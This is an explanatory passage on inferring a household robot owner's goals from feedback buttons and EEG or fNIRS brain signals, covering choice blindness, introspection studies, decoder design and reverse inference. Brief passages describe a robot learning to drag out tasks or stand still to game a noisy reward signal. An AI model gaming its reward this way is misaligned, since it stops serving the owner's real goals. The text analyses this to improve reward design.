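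Detection rates varied in later studies. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* changed people's answers on a scale from "not sympathetic" to "sympathetic", and participants detected 40.5% of 264 changes. The rate also depends on when researchers ask. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people in Singapore chose between faces on a computer and reported 16.9% of the swaps when they happened. Twelve people reported at least one swap at the time, and another 12 mentioned the swaps afterwards, when asked whether there had been any problems. Counting both groups, 75% of participants had noticed.

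People may notice a swap and keep quiet about it. They might think they pressed the wrong key, or suspect a trick and feel awkward about pointing it out. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of unreported noticing in two experiments with 64 people. A computer swapped 8 of the pictures each person chose, while a camera measured the person's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person reported them, and participants often indicated afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them.

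These results suggest that 13% is too low an estimate of how many swaps people notice. Grassi and colleagues go further and call them conclusive evidence that people detect swaps they don't report, which seems too strong. A person's pupils might respond to a mismatch that she isn't aware of. The researchers had also explained the swaps before they asked people to identify them, which makes it easier for people to believe they had noticed all along.

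Most of these choices also mattered little to the people who made them. *People confabulate with high confidence* argues that people tend to invent confident explanations for decisions they made on only weak grounds. Petitmengin and colleagues have found that choice blindness becomes less common when an interviewer guides people through their memory of making the choice, so it doesn't show that people are generally ignorant of what they chose. But people can give reasons for a choice they never made, so a designer can't assume that an explanation of a button press is correct because it is fluent.

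### Reports people get right

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, attribute many inaccurate reports to the questions researchers ask. They argue that people can reliably report what they are paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory. A person asked about something she never paid attention to has to infer the answer, as an outsider would. The person who chose the stockings on the right presumably never thought about their position, so she had no memory of it to report.

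Ericsson and Simon therefore distinguish thinking aloud during a task from answering questions afterwards. Thinking aloud shouldn't change how people do the task if they only voice thoughts they would have had anyway, but asking them to justify each step might. Unlike questions about one occasion, general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" require people to combine whatever they remember into a summary. People also have less to report about things they do often, because familiar steps become automatic. An owner who has used a feedback button for a year may find it harder to describe a press than she did in her first week.

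*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough recent evidence in favour of asking. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights and shortcuts that best explained each person's choices.

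The correlation between the reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were nearly as high with those participants excluded (0.75 and 0.82). People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% reported the right combination, while 17% would be expected from guessing.

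Morris and colleagues also repeated the comparison with outsiders. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights and shortcuts more accurately. The participants had no such incentive, but their reports were still more accurate. Their average correlations for the weights were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain themselves no better than strangers do. The participants' accuracy also surprised other researchers. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, the mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80.

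The disagreement with older studies may come partly from how those studies checked people's reports. They assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. If someone used a shortcut and reported it accurately, the older studies may have counted that report as a mistake.

However, the conditions favoured accurate reports. The table named every attribute, and people had instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing. Decisions at home rarely come with either. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves didn't predict who would be accurate, so a designer can't use them to find the owners whose reports are reliable.

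People can also report their motives. Carlson (2023) found that people's reports of their social motives agreed closely with their choices, were more accurate than observers' inferences, and accurately reflected the change when an experiment shifted their preferences. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. An owner may similarly be reluctant to admit that she pressed thumbs up because the robot flattered her.

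### Questions worth asking

None of these studies asked people about feedback buttons for robots, so applying them to buttons takes some extrapolation. They suggest that people are good at reporting what they noticed, believed or were trying to do on a recent occasion, and which features mattered to them when those features were clearly laid out. They are worse at reporting influences they didn't notice or wouldn't think relevant, and general rules for things they do by habit. Some questions about a thumbs up might therefore compare as follows:

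| Question to the owner | Likely quality of the answer |
|---|---|
| "What did you want the robot to do just then?" | Good, if asked soon after the press |
| "Did you think the papers were in the file?" | Good, if she had thought about it |
| "Did it matter more that the table was clear or that the robot was quick?" | Fairly good |
| "Would you have pressed if it had done better yesterday?" | Doubtful |
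| "How do you decide when to press?" | Poor, unless someone taught her a rule |

The exception in the last row comes from Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people can describe their judgements fairly well when their training or culture gives them explicit rules. Stockbrokers can say roughly how they weigh up a company because someone taught them how to do it.

The table applies to other signals too. Wilson and Dunn's *Self-Knowledge* lists motor learning among the processes that are largely inaccessible to consciousness. Someone demonstrating how to carry a full cup can say where she wanted it to go, but probably not how she adjusted her grip.

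Asking people why they press a feedback button can help a designer think of interpretations he may have overlooked. For example, a robot's owner might say she presses it to cheer the robot on. To find out how often people press the button for that reason, the designer needs to watch them use it.

### The planted-goal test

Watching people at home isn't enough, because the designer doesn't know what they want and so can't check his conclusions. In a planted-goal test, he gives people a goal himself and checks whether an interpretation can recover it from their signals. The test goes like this:

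1. Choose several possible goals and assign them to participants at random, in equal numbers. Give participants a reason to care, for instance by paying them when the robot achieves the goal.
2. Have the participants convey the goal using only the signal, such as a thumbs-up button. Record what the robot did, what they could see, and when they didn't press.
3. Write down at least two interpretations, and use the data from some of the participants to set any adjustable numbers in them, such as β.
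4. Without changing those numbers, use each interpretation to infer the goals of new participants from their signals alone.
5. Compare how often each interpretation finds the right goal, how much probability it gives to that goal, and how much harm a robot would do by acting on its mistakes.

The new participants are essential because an interpretation with enough adjustable parameters can fit the first group's habits without working for anyone else. More presses from the same people don't solve this, since someone who presses generously one day will probably do so the next.

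Assigning the goals in equal numbers, and building that equal split into the program, prevents one kind of false success. In Milli and Dragan's example, a model appeared to work because its error offset a wrong assumption about which goal was more common.

The robot's behaviour also has to distinguish between the interpretations. If it only does things that everyone would approve of, most interpretations will look equally good. It helps to have other people guess the goals from the same recordings. If their guesses are much more accurate than those of every interpretation, the signal contains information that the interpretations are missing.

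The experiments with the bus game and the coloured tiles included parts of this test, because the researchers had set the rewards. Similarly, Morris and colleagues simulated decision-makers with known weights and shortcuts, and checked that their method could recover those weights and shortcuts from the simulated choices. Such a simulation shows that a method works if people behave as the model assumes, but testing whether they do requires real participants.

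### Predicting the presses and recovering the goal

Choosing the interpretation that best predicts when people press can go wrong, though it might seem easier. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how.

A designer tells 100 people to get a robot to clear the whole table, and another 100 to get it to clear the plates but leave the papers. Each of them watches the robot take away nine plates, one at a time, and then the papers. After each move, they can press thumbs up or do nothing. Everyone wants the plates gone, but people don't bother to press after most of them:

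| Move | Presses from people who want the table clear | Presses from people who want the papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Each plate | 20% | 20% |
| The papers | 60% | 30% |

People press more after the robot's last move, whether or not it was right, perhaps because the robot has finished and they want to be polite.

The designer starts with a simple interpretation, in which people press at one rate after correct moves and at another after mistakes. He estimates both rates from all the moves. The 1,800 plates and the 100 correct removals of the papers received 360 + 60 = 420 presses, a rate of 22%. The 100 mistaken removals of the papers received 30 presses, a rate of 30%. According to this "all-moves" interpretation, people press more often after mistakes.

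He could also estimate the two rates from the last move alone, which gives 60% for correct moves and 30% for mistakes. This "last-move" interpretation greatly overestimates how often people press after plates.

Now he tests both interpretations on 200 new people who behave in the same way. Removing the plates is correct under both goals, so only the response to the last move helps identify which goal a person had. Under the all-moves interpretation, if someone presses, the probability that she wanted the papers left is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.22), or 58%. If she doesn't press, the other goal is more likely. This interpretation is right for the 40 people who wanted a clear table and didn't press, and the 30 who wanted the papers left and did. The last-move interpretation leads to the opposite conclusions, so it is right for the other 130.

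| Interpretation | Typical probability given to what people did | Goals recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All-moves | 59% | 35% |
| Last-move | 44% | 65% |
| Separate rates for plates and papers | 60% | 65% |

The middle column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that each interpretation assigned to people's presses and silences, given their goals. The all-moves interpretation does much better than the last-move one on this measure, but it is worse than a coin toss at identifying what people want.

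This happens because predictions are scored on everything that affects pressing, while inferences about goals depend only on how the probability of a press *differs* between goals. In this example, nine-tenths of the moves show only how often people press after a plate. The all-moves interpretation estimates that rate almost correctly, which raises its prediction score more than its mistake about the one move that matters for inferring goals lowers it.

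The interpretation in the last row, which allows for the extra presses at the end, does best on both prediction and recovery, so the two needn't conflict. It predicts only slightly better than the all-moves interpretation, but it recovers 65% of the goals instead of 35%. A designer who looked only at predictions might think the extra rates weren't worth adding.

### Assigned goals and real ones

People may communicate an assigned goal differently from one of their own. A participant told to leave the papers alone can state her goal clearly, and it stays the same throughout the experiment. At home, she may not think about the papers until the robot touches them, or she may want them moved but not by a robot. She may also change her mind when she sees the empty table.

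Her reasons for pressing the button can also differ. In a laboratory, she knows that her task is to convey the goal, so she may press to teach. At home, she may just be reacting, or she may ignore the button for a week. The researchers chose the goal in the experiment, so participants have no embarrassing preference to hide. Morris and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own study, since the weights people used for homes in a table may differ from those they would use when looking for somewhere to live.

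A designer can narrow this gap. Participants could learn from experience which outcomes pay well, rather than reading the goal on a card. They could also use the button during other work and learn only afterwards that their presses were being studied. Carlson's experiments suggest shifting what people actually prefer and checking whether the inferences shift too. The designer could also test the interpretation on goals people already have, if there is later evidence of what they wanted, such as whether an owner takes her papers back out of the file. That evidence also needs interpreting, because she might take them out just to read them.

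A bad result is more informative than a good one. If an interpretation can't recover a clear goal from paid participants who are trying to convey it, it will probably do no better with the vague and changeable wishes of someone at home. A good result only shows that the interpretation works for people with an assigned goal.

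## Building a decoder for EEG signals

A designer can't run a planted-goal test on a raw EEG recording. The recording is a set of wavy lines, one for each electrode, that mixes the brain's response to the robot with everything else the electrodes picked up. To infer the owner's goal from it, the designer first needs a decoder, a trained program that turns the recording into a label such as "error" or "no error". Building a decoder takes a series of decisions that a button doesn't require, and a poor choice at any point makes the label less reliable.

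### What the electrodes pick up

Brain cells signal to one another with chemicals. When these chemicals reach a cell, charged particles flow across its membrane and slightly change the voltage around it. The change from one cell is far too weak to measure through the skull. An electrode on the scalp picks up the summed changes from a great many cells, mostly in the brain's outer layer. These cells must be active at the same time and point in roughly the same direction, or their voltages cancel out.

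Signals from deep in the brain barely reach the scalp, and the skull spreads out the rest, so each electrode also records activity from some distance away. Poole and Lee describe EEG as precise to within milliseconds about when something happened, but poor at showing where. The electrodes also pick up electrical signals from blinks, jaw clenching and the wiring in the walls, and Poole and Lee compare finding one signal in all this to following one conversation at a noisy party.

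An event-related potential is a short series of dips and peaks in the EEG that follows an event, such as a flash of light or a robot's move, with about the same timing each time. Suppose the response is 5 microvolts (millionths of a volt) high and the unrelated activity varies by about 20 microvolts, so the response is hard to see in one recording. Averaging 100 recordings leaves the response at 5 microvolts but shrinks the unrelated activity by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, to 2 microvolts. These numbers are invented, like those in the worked examples below, but real responses are also typically a few microvolts high against a background of tens. A robot that has to respond to feedback on its latest move can't wait for 100 recordings.

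The error-related potential, or ErrP, follows an error that a person makes or sees. Poole and Lee describe it as a negative dip 80 to 300 milliseconds after the error and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. In an average of 185 recordings from one person, the dip came at about 250 milliseconds and the peak at about 350. The response is usually strongest on the midline of the scalp, a little in front of the crown. This spot is above the anterior cingulate cortex, which *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) links to error detection in both monkeys and people.

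ErrPs interest robot designers because they occur in many tasks and after errors that people see, hear or feel. However, other responses overlap with them. Rare events produce a positive peak called the P300 after about 300 milliseconds, so a peak at that time may mean only that something unusual happened.

### From a recording to a label

To train a decoder, the designer needs examples of the owner's EEG after events he already knows to be right or wrong. He therefore has to decide what counts as an error before the robot has learned anything about her goals. Xu and colleagues recorded people watching a game in which a cart has to catch a falling egg and the correct move is obvious, then used the decoder on a maze. They criticise earlier studies for training the decoder on the same task or a similar one, because the designers needed the knowledge that the learner was supposed to acquire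 in order to label the errors.

A single label can also cover errors that the brain responds to differently. In the maze, Xu and colleagues' decoder recognised 77% of the errors in which the agent moved to a wrong square and 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed still.

The designer next cuts out the part of the recording that follows each event, which requires deciding when the event happened. A button press can be timed directly. In Xu and colleagues' games, the agent jumped to a new position every 1.5 seconds, and the game sent each move to the recording computer. The researchers kept 800 milliseconds of EEG for each move and measured it against a baseline from the 200 milliseconds before the move.

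When a robot arm reaches smoothly towards the wrong cup, there is no clear moment when the mistake becomes visible. Its owner might notice as soon as the arm turns, or half a second later. In Poole and Lee's example, the dip and the peak are only 100 milliseconds apart, so a time marker that is off by that much can put the peak where the decoder expects the dip.

A filter then removes voltage changes that are too slow or too fast to belong to the response, such as drift from sweat and interference from electrical wiring. Researchers often filter the whole recording before cutting it up. Xu and colleagues kept frequencies from 0.5 to 40 cycles per second. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, kept only 1 to 20. A narrower range removes more noise but may also remove part of the response. The designer also has to choose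 a reference, since a voltage is always a difference between two points. One option is to subtract the average voltage across all electrodes from the voltage at each electrode.

Blinks are a bigger problem because one blink can produce a voltage many times larger than an ErrP. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026), which analyses EEG from people learning through reward and punishment, discards any recording that goes beyond 150 microvolts in either direction. This loses some data in a laboratory, but at home it would leave the robot without feedback on some of its actions. The alternative is to estimate the blink's contribution and subtract it, which risks removing some brain activity too. If people tend to look away when a robot makes a mistake, a decoder may also do well by detecting their eye movements. The robot could still learn from this, but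 the decoder would not be detecting the brain response it was designed to detect.

A two-second recording from 32 electrodes at 256 readings per second, as in Kim, Shin and Lee's study, contains 16,384 numbers. With only a few hundred labelled examples, a classifier can easily find patterns in so many numbers that are there by chance. The designer therefore reduces each recording to a smaller set of features, and has to decide which ones. *Learning under noisy supervision* uses three:

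- the strength of a slow rhythm at an electrode near the front of the midline;
- the strength of a faster rhythm at several electrodes at the front;
- the height of the P300 at an electrode further back.

Xu and colleagues average the examples of each type to get a typical response to errors and a typical response to correct moves. They look for combinations of electrodes in which these responses stand out from the noise, then describe each new recording by how its signals vary with one another and with the typical responses. Kim, Shin and Lee use EEGNet, a small neural network that learns its own features.

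The classifier learns to score each recording, and the designer sets a threshold above which a recording counts as an error. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the training examples. This choice treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which may suit a game. The owner of a robot that carries kitchen knives would probably accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors.

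A decoder that works for one person may fail for another, because people differ in the thickness of their skulls and the folds of their brains. The cap also sits slightly differently each time, and a tired person may respond less. Before the robot can use a new owner's EEG, she may have to sit through a set of labelled events so that the designer can adjust the decoder to her, and perhaps do so again the following week. A feedback button doesn't need this calibration, but with EEG the designer has to decide how much of the owner's time to spend on it.

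Finally, the designer must turn the decoder's output into a reward for the learning program. If the output is a label, he can subtract a point for every detected error, but he must also decide how to treat the absence of an ErrP. According to Poole and Lee, researchers treat it either as no feedback or as approval. If the output is a probability p that the person saw an error, he needs a formula. Kim, Shin and Lee use 1 − p. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use 0.5 − p, so the reward is zero when the person is as likely as not to have seen an error (p = 0.5).

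Both formulas reward the robot for each step that looks free of errors. If the task ends once the cup is in the cupboard, the robot may get more reward by taking longer, much like the one that kept moving the cup in and out. A robot that treats the decoder's output as evidence avoids this, but its designer has to supply two other numbers: how often the decoder reports an error after real errors, and how often it does so after correct moves.

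### How often a detection is right

Suppose a robot makes an error on 10% of its steps. The decoder detects 75% of these errors and gives a false alarm after 20% of the correct steps. Over 1,000 steps, the results would be:

| | Decoder reports an error | Decoder reports no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Correct steps | 180 | 720 | 900 |

Only 75 of the 255 errors that the decoder reports (29%) are real, because most steps are correct and some correct steps trigger false alarms. When the decoder reports no error, the probability of an error falls from 10% to about 3%.

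The decoder labels 795 of the 1,000 steps correctly, an accuracy of about 80%. A useless decoder that never reported an error would label 900 correctly. It is therefore hard to judge an accuracy figure without knowing what share of the test steps were errors.

Detecting an error more than once for the same action gives stronger evidence that the error is real. Each detection multiplies the odds by 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75. The odds start at 1 to 9, so the probability of a real error is 29% after one detection, 61% after two and 85% after three.

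This assumes that the detections are independent, which is hard to arrange. An action normally produces one response in each observer, so the robot would have to repeat the action or more people would have to watch. By the second time, the owner may expect the mistake and respond less. Repeating a correct move may also repeat a false alarm, for example if the move makes a loud noise that always triggers the decoder. In the extreme case, every repetition gives the same result as the first, and three detections still mean a real error only 29% of the time.

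The base rate also matters when the decoder outputs a probability. If a designer trains it on equal numbers of errors and correct moves, with the same rates of detection and false alarms, then 0.75 / 0.95 = 79% of detections in the training data are real errors. At home, where only 10% of steps are errors, the decoder will still output 79% after a detection, although the true figure is 29%. Under Kim, Shin and Jang's formula, the robot gets a penalty of 0.29 at 79%, but a reward of 0.21 at 29%.

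Even so, a robot can learn from such a decoder. If the robot loses one point each time the decoder detects an error, it loses an average of 0.75 points per actual error and 0.20 per correct step, so with enough repetition it can learn which actions are worse. Poole and Lee report that learning programs often succeeded with fairly poor decoders.

The false alarms still do harm, because the robot would lose an average of 2 points on a task with ten correct steps. If finishing earns fewer points than that, and standing still triggers no detections, the robot scores higher by standing still. Averaging also fails when the false alarms aren't spread evenly. If the noisy but correct move sets one off 80% of the time, the robot will learn to avoid that move more than real mistakes.

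### Training game players and robots

Early systems used ErrPs for simple corrections. Poole and Lee describe typing programs that undid a letter when the user's brain responded to it as a mistake. In a study by Chavarriaga and Millán, a program looking for a target became less likely to repeat a move after the decoder detected an ErrP. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used live EEG to correct a robot when it made the wrong choice. The machine had few options in these tasks, so learning that one choice was wrong greatly narrowed down what it should do instead.

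Xu and colleagues tried harder games, including a maze on a grid of 100 squares. They recruited five people, although a table of decoding results lists twelve. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the decoder scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct move. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The decoder scored 0.89 when they trained and tested it on the maze. It scored 0.81 on the maze after training on the egg game, but only 0.69 after training on a simpler game in which a cursor moves left or right to reach a target. So some of what it learned carried over to a new task, though how much depended on the training game. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a decoder trained on some people would work on others.

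One of the two uses of the decoded signals was to deduct points from the agent whenever its move produced an ErrP. Learning the maze this way took about 2,070 human responses on average. At one move every 1.5 seconds, a person would have to watch for almost an hour to give that many, but the recording sessions lasted less than 15 minutes, so these runs presumably reused recorded responses.

The other method needs the person only before training starts. She watches 10 or 20 complete games while the researchers record her EEG. A program then estimates how good she thinks each move is. It assumes that she would choose moves according to the Boltzmann formula, and if the decoder finds no ErrP after a move, it counts this as evidence that she would have made that move. The program turns these estimates into an extra reward for the agent and reduces the weight of this reward as training continues,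 so that decoding mistakes matter less.

With 20 games, this method needed an average of 506 responses, 76% fewer than the first. Xu and colleagues report that it made the agent learn about 2.25 times as fast as without EEG. It also did better than a simpler method that trained a neural network directly on the decoded labels. They tested this on only two people, but it suggests that a model that expects human judgements to be noisy can learn more from a poor decoder's labels.

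Xu and colleagues also claim that EEG is better than asking people to label each move with a key. They collected 281 responses from online workers who labeled moves this way in a maze where 80% of the moves were correct. The table below leaves out workers who responded to fewer than half of the moves.

| Source of the labels | Correct moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
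| Keys, one move every 1.5 seconds | 74% | 53% |
| Keys, one move every second | 70% | 53% |
| Keys, one move every half second | 56% | 22% |
| EEG, one move every 1.5 seconds | 70% | 73% |

EEG was clearly better at identifying wrong moves, but not at identifying correct ones. If a fifth of the moves were wrong, as in the online maze, 38% of the errors detected at these rates would be real. The comparison also favours EEG because it compares people in a laboratory with anonymous online workers, some of whom may have paid little attention. Poole and Lee consider it an open question whether brain signals provide faster or more consistent feedback than buttons.

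The two robot studies from 2025 used a simulated arm that had to pick up an object and take it to a target without hitting obstacles. Both replayed EEG from a public dataset rather than recording their own. The dataset came from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a real robot make mistakes. For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on data from the other eleven. These are the only two experiments described here that trained a machine using decoders built without the person's own data. Kim, Shin and Lee report that decoding accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most people, but barely better than chance for some.

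Kim, Shin and Lee compared three kinds of reward. With only points for success and penalties for collisions, the arm had a success rate of 0% late in training. Adding the EEG reward raised this to 39%, while adding a hand-designed reward for staying close to a good path gave 54%. They call the last two results comparable, which seems generous. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the same experiment, so it is not a replication.

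Kim, Shin and Jang trained the arm for longer and varied the weight of the EEG reward. The success rate was 22% without EEG, 37% at a weight of 0.3, and 14% at a weight of 0.5. They suggest that a large weight amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious. False alarms might have this effect. But in Kim, Shin and Lee's study, the highest weight they tried, 0.7, worked best. The two studies used different reward formulas, and their results varied a lot between runs. In Kim, Shin and Jang's study, the success rates had standard deviations of about 40 percentage points, so some of the differences between weights may be due to chance.

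A more basic problem is that the 12 people never saw the simulated arm. Kim, Shin and Jang say they fed the recordings to the decoder one after another, but neither paper explains how each recording was matched to what the arm had just done. If the researchers paired recordings of errors with moves that the simulation counted as errors, the arm was learning from a noisy version of the simulation's own rules. That would show that a learner can handle a realistic amount of decoding noise, but not that it can discover what someone watching it wants.

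A live system would also have to deal with the delay in the ErrP. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) points out that this signal comes only after the error, and that most methods need someone to wear electrodes while the machine is working. It instead uses recorded EEG to train a model that predicts the brain's response from pictures of the road, and makes the prediction part of the reward for a self-driving program. Once the model is trained, nobody has to wear electrodes. But its predictions may be wrong in situations that none of the recorded people saw.

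### Measuring blood flow

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead and measures changes in the brain's blood flow. It is less affected by movement than EEG and shows more precisely where the activity is, but the signal lags by 5 to 7 seconds. A decoder that uses it can't easily isolate the response to a single move, so it has to evaluate a longer stretch of behaviour.

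In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people and excluded two from the analysis. Participants watched or controlled a simulated robot arm and two games, Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird. When they only watched, the agent performed well until a random point, then badly for the rest of the attempt. The decoder had to classify performance as good or bad, or as good, mediocre or very bad.

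The researchers scored the decoders with F1, a measure that falls when a decoder either misses cases or raises false alarms. The averages across the six combinations of task and role were:

| Test | Two categories | Three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| New data from people in the training set | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| New people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New people, after training on 20% of their data | 0.55 | 0.41 |

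The decoder did no better than guessing on new people. A small amount of data from them helped, but with two categories the decoder was still far less reliable than it had been for the people it was originally trained on.

The higher scores for familiar people may also be too optimistic. The researchers divided each recording into windows of about 5 to 7 seconds, with a new window starting every 1 or 2 seconds, so neighbouring windows contained mostly the same data. If some of these windows were in the training set and their neighbours were in the test set, the decoder could score well just by recognising the same few seconds. Attention may have been a problem too, since some participants called watching Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird "boring", and owners may also get bored watching a robot repeat the same chore.

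Santaniello and colleagues didn't use the signals to train an agent, but *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) does, with recorded signals from a limited dataset. It adds the signals to the reward, and also uses them to adjust the agent's estimates of how good each action is and to decide which past attempts the agent should learn from most.

### Preferences from people reading

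Harada and Oseki tried to train a language model with EEG, using recordings of 12 people who had read 400 sentences from film reviews for an earlier study. An eye tracker had shown which word each person was looking at, so the researchers could match the EEG to individual words. Their decoder, also a large language model, received the text of two sentences together with the EEG and had to pick the one a reader would prefer.

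The readers, however, had only judged whether each review was positive, negative or neutral. They had never compared two sentences or said which ones they liked. Harada and Oseki took the labels from an existing dataset of film reviews and counted the more positive sentence in each pair as the preferred one. Someone who enjoys a harsh review of a bad film would therefore count as preferring the kinder one.

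The decoder chose the labelled sentence 79.3% of the time from the text alone and 82.9% with the EEG added. Replacing the EEG with random noise lowered the figure to 75.4%. A second version of the language model gave a similar pattern, with 79.1% from the text alone, 81.6% with EEG and 77.4% with noise. The EEG seems to contain some useful information, but the decoder could get most of its answers from the text. Giving it real EEG from the wrong sentence would be a stricter test than random noise, because it would show whether the benefit came from the reader's response to that particular sentence.

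Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train a smaller language model, GPT-2-large, to write positive film reviews. Another language model rated the resulting reviews about as positive as those of a model trained on explicit human ratings, perhaps slightly more positive. When given the start of a complaint about whether anyone needed a 77-minute film on its subject, the trained model continued with "Absolutely!" and praised the film.

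The researchers tested the decoder on sentences that were not in its training data, but the readers were the same people whose EEG it was trained on. The results therefore don't show whether it would work for new people, for whom the near-infrared decoders failed.

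## What a decoded brain signal says about goals

Even if a household robot could detect error-related potentials (ErrPs) in its owner's EEG with perfect accuracy, it would still have to infer her goals, because the label only records whether her brain produced an ErrP.

### From brain activity to mental states

Neuroscientists usually give people a known task and see how it affects the brain. They call reasoning in the other direction, from brain activity to a mental process, "reverse inference". *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes a typical case. Earlier studies found a region was active when people received rewards. The same region is active in a new study, so the researchers conclude that their participants found something rewarding. In one of Poldrack's examples, researchers compared rats suckling their pups with rats receiving cocaine.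 The striatum, a structure linked to reward, was more active during suckling, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the striatum may be active for other reasons. Poldrack uses the weather as an example. It never rains without clouds, but if it rains on 20% of days and is cloudy on 30%, it rains on only two-thirds of cloudy days.

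The strength of a reverse inference depends on how selective the region is, meaning how much more often it is active when the process takes place than when it doesn't. Poldrack estimated this for part of Broca's area, which many researchers associate with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 19.1% of the comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of those that didn't. Someone who was 50% confident that a task involved language should be 69% confident after seeing activity there. Someone who started at 5% should be only 11% confident.

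Smaller regions were more selective. Activity in a cube 4 millimetres wide multiplied the odds that language was involved by 4.5, compared with only 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. This is discouraging for EEG, since each electrode picks up activity from a wide area.

Researchers have already misinterpreted activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies beneath the spot where ErrPs are strongest. *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023) recounts that many papers took this activity as a sign of mental conflict. Later work showed that physical or mental effort also activates the region, even without conflict. But the paper rejects the view that all reverse inferences are invalid. Bayes' rule supports this, because a response that rarely occurs without disapproval would be good evidence of disapproval.

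Poldrack points out that reverse inferences from behaviour have the same limits. A button press can also have several causes. Most people can think of some of them, such as satisfaction, encouragement or politeness, but few owners could list the causes of a dip in voltage at the front of the scalp.

### A perfect decoder and an ambiguous response

The following example, with invented numbers, assumes a decoder that never makes a mistake. A robot's owner disapproves of 5% of the things it does. Another 15% are unexpected, but she doesn't mind them. The brain response follows 90% of the events she disapproves of, 60% of the merely unexpected ones, and nothing else. Over 1,000 events, the results would be:

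| The owner's reaction | Brain response | No response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproves | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Finds it unexpected but acceptable | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Neither | 0 | 800 | 800 |

Only 45 of the 135 responses, one in three, mean that she disapproves. A robot that treated every response as disapproval would mostly learn to avoid surprising her. It might stop putting her papers in the right file unprompted because doing so startled her the first time. The absence of a response is much more informative, since it lowers the probability of disapproval from 5% to 0.6%.

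Repeated detections helped with the noisy decoder described earlier because each one made it less likely that the decoder was wrong. Here the decoder is never wrong, so a second headset would detect the same 135 responses, and two-thirds of them would still come from harmless surprises.

Another test is to have the robot repeat the action. The owner may expect it the second time, so a second brain response would be a better sign of disapproval than the first, provided that disapproval can cause a response without surprise.

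The designer can also make surprises less common. If the robot announced each move in advance, merely unexpected events might fall from 15% to 3% and cause only 18 responses. Then 45 of the 63 responses, or 71%, would mean disapproval. This calculation also assumes that the owner's brain responds to an action she dislikes even when she expected it.

### Disapproval or surprise

Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what the response tracks. Most of the evidence concerns a signal closely related to the ErrP, the feedback-related negativity, which is a dip in the EEG about a quarter of a second after someone learns of an outcome. According to *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error* (2014), some researchers have taken a larger dip as a sign that people value the outcome less, for instance in studies of unfair treatment.

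The dispute is about two kinds of prediction error, which *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* (2020) distinguishes:

signed error = outcome − expectation

unsigned error = size of the difference, ignoring its sign

If the owner expects a result worth 5 and gets 2, the signed error is −3. If she gets 8, it is +3. The unsigned error is 3 in both cases. A response that tracked the signed error would show whether the robot had done better or worse than she expected, but one that tracked the unsigned error would show only how surprised she was.

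An influential theory from 2002 holds that the dip reflects the signed error. Other researchers have found evidence that it reflects surprise. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, tested the two explanations with money and painful electric shocks, and favoured surprise for both. In *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses* (2025), the dip was generally larger after unexpected social feedback, whether the feedback was better or worse than expected. A third view is that the dip shows only whether an outcome is good or bad. *Early Salience Signals Predict Interindividual Asymmetry in Decision Accuracy* (2024) supports this view with evidence from a related EEG signal, which the amount of surprise did not significantly explain.

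Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the dip. *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks* (2025) explains that the dip's average height over a period of time tends to differ between good and bad outcomes. Studies that measure from the top of the preceding peak to the bottom of the dip consistently find that it reflects how far the outcome was from what people expected. Two designers using different measures could therefore interpret the same recordings differently.

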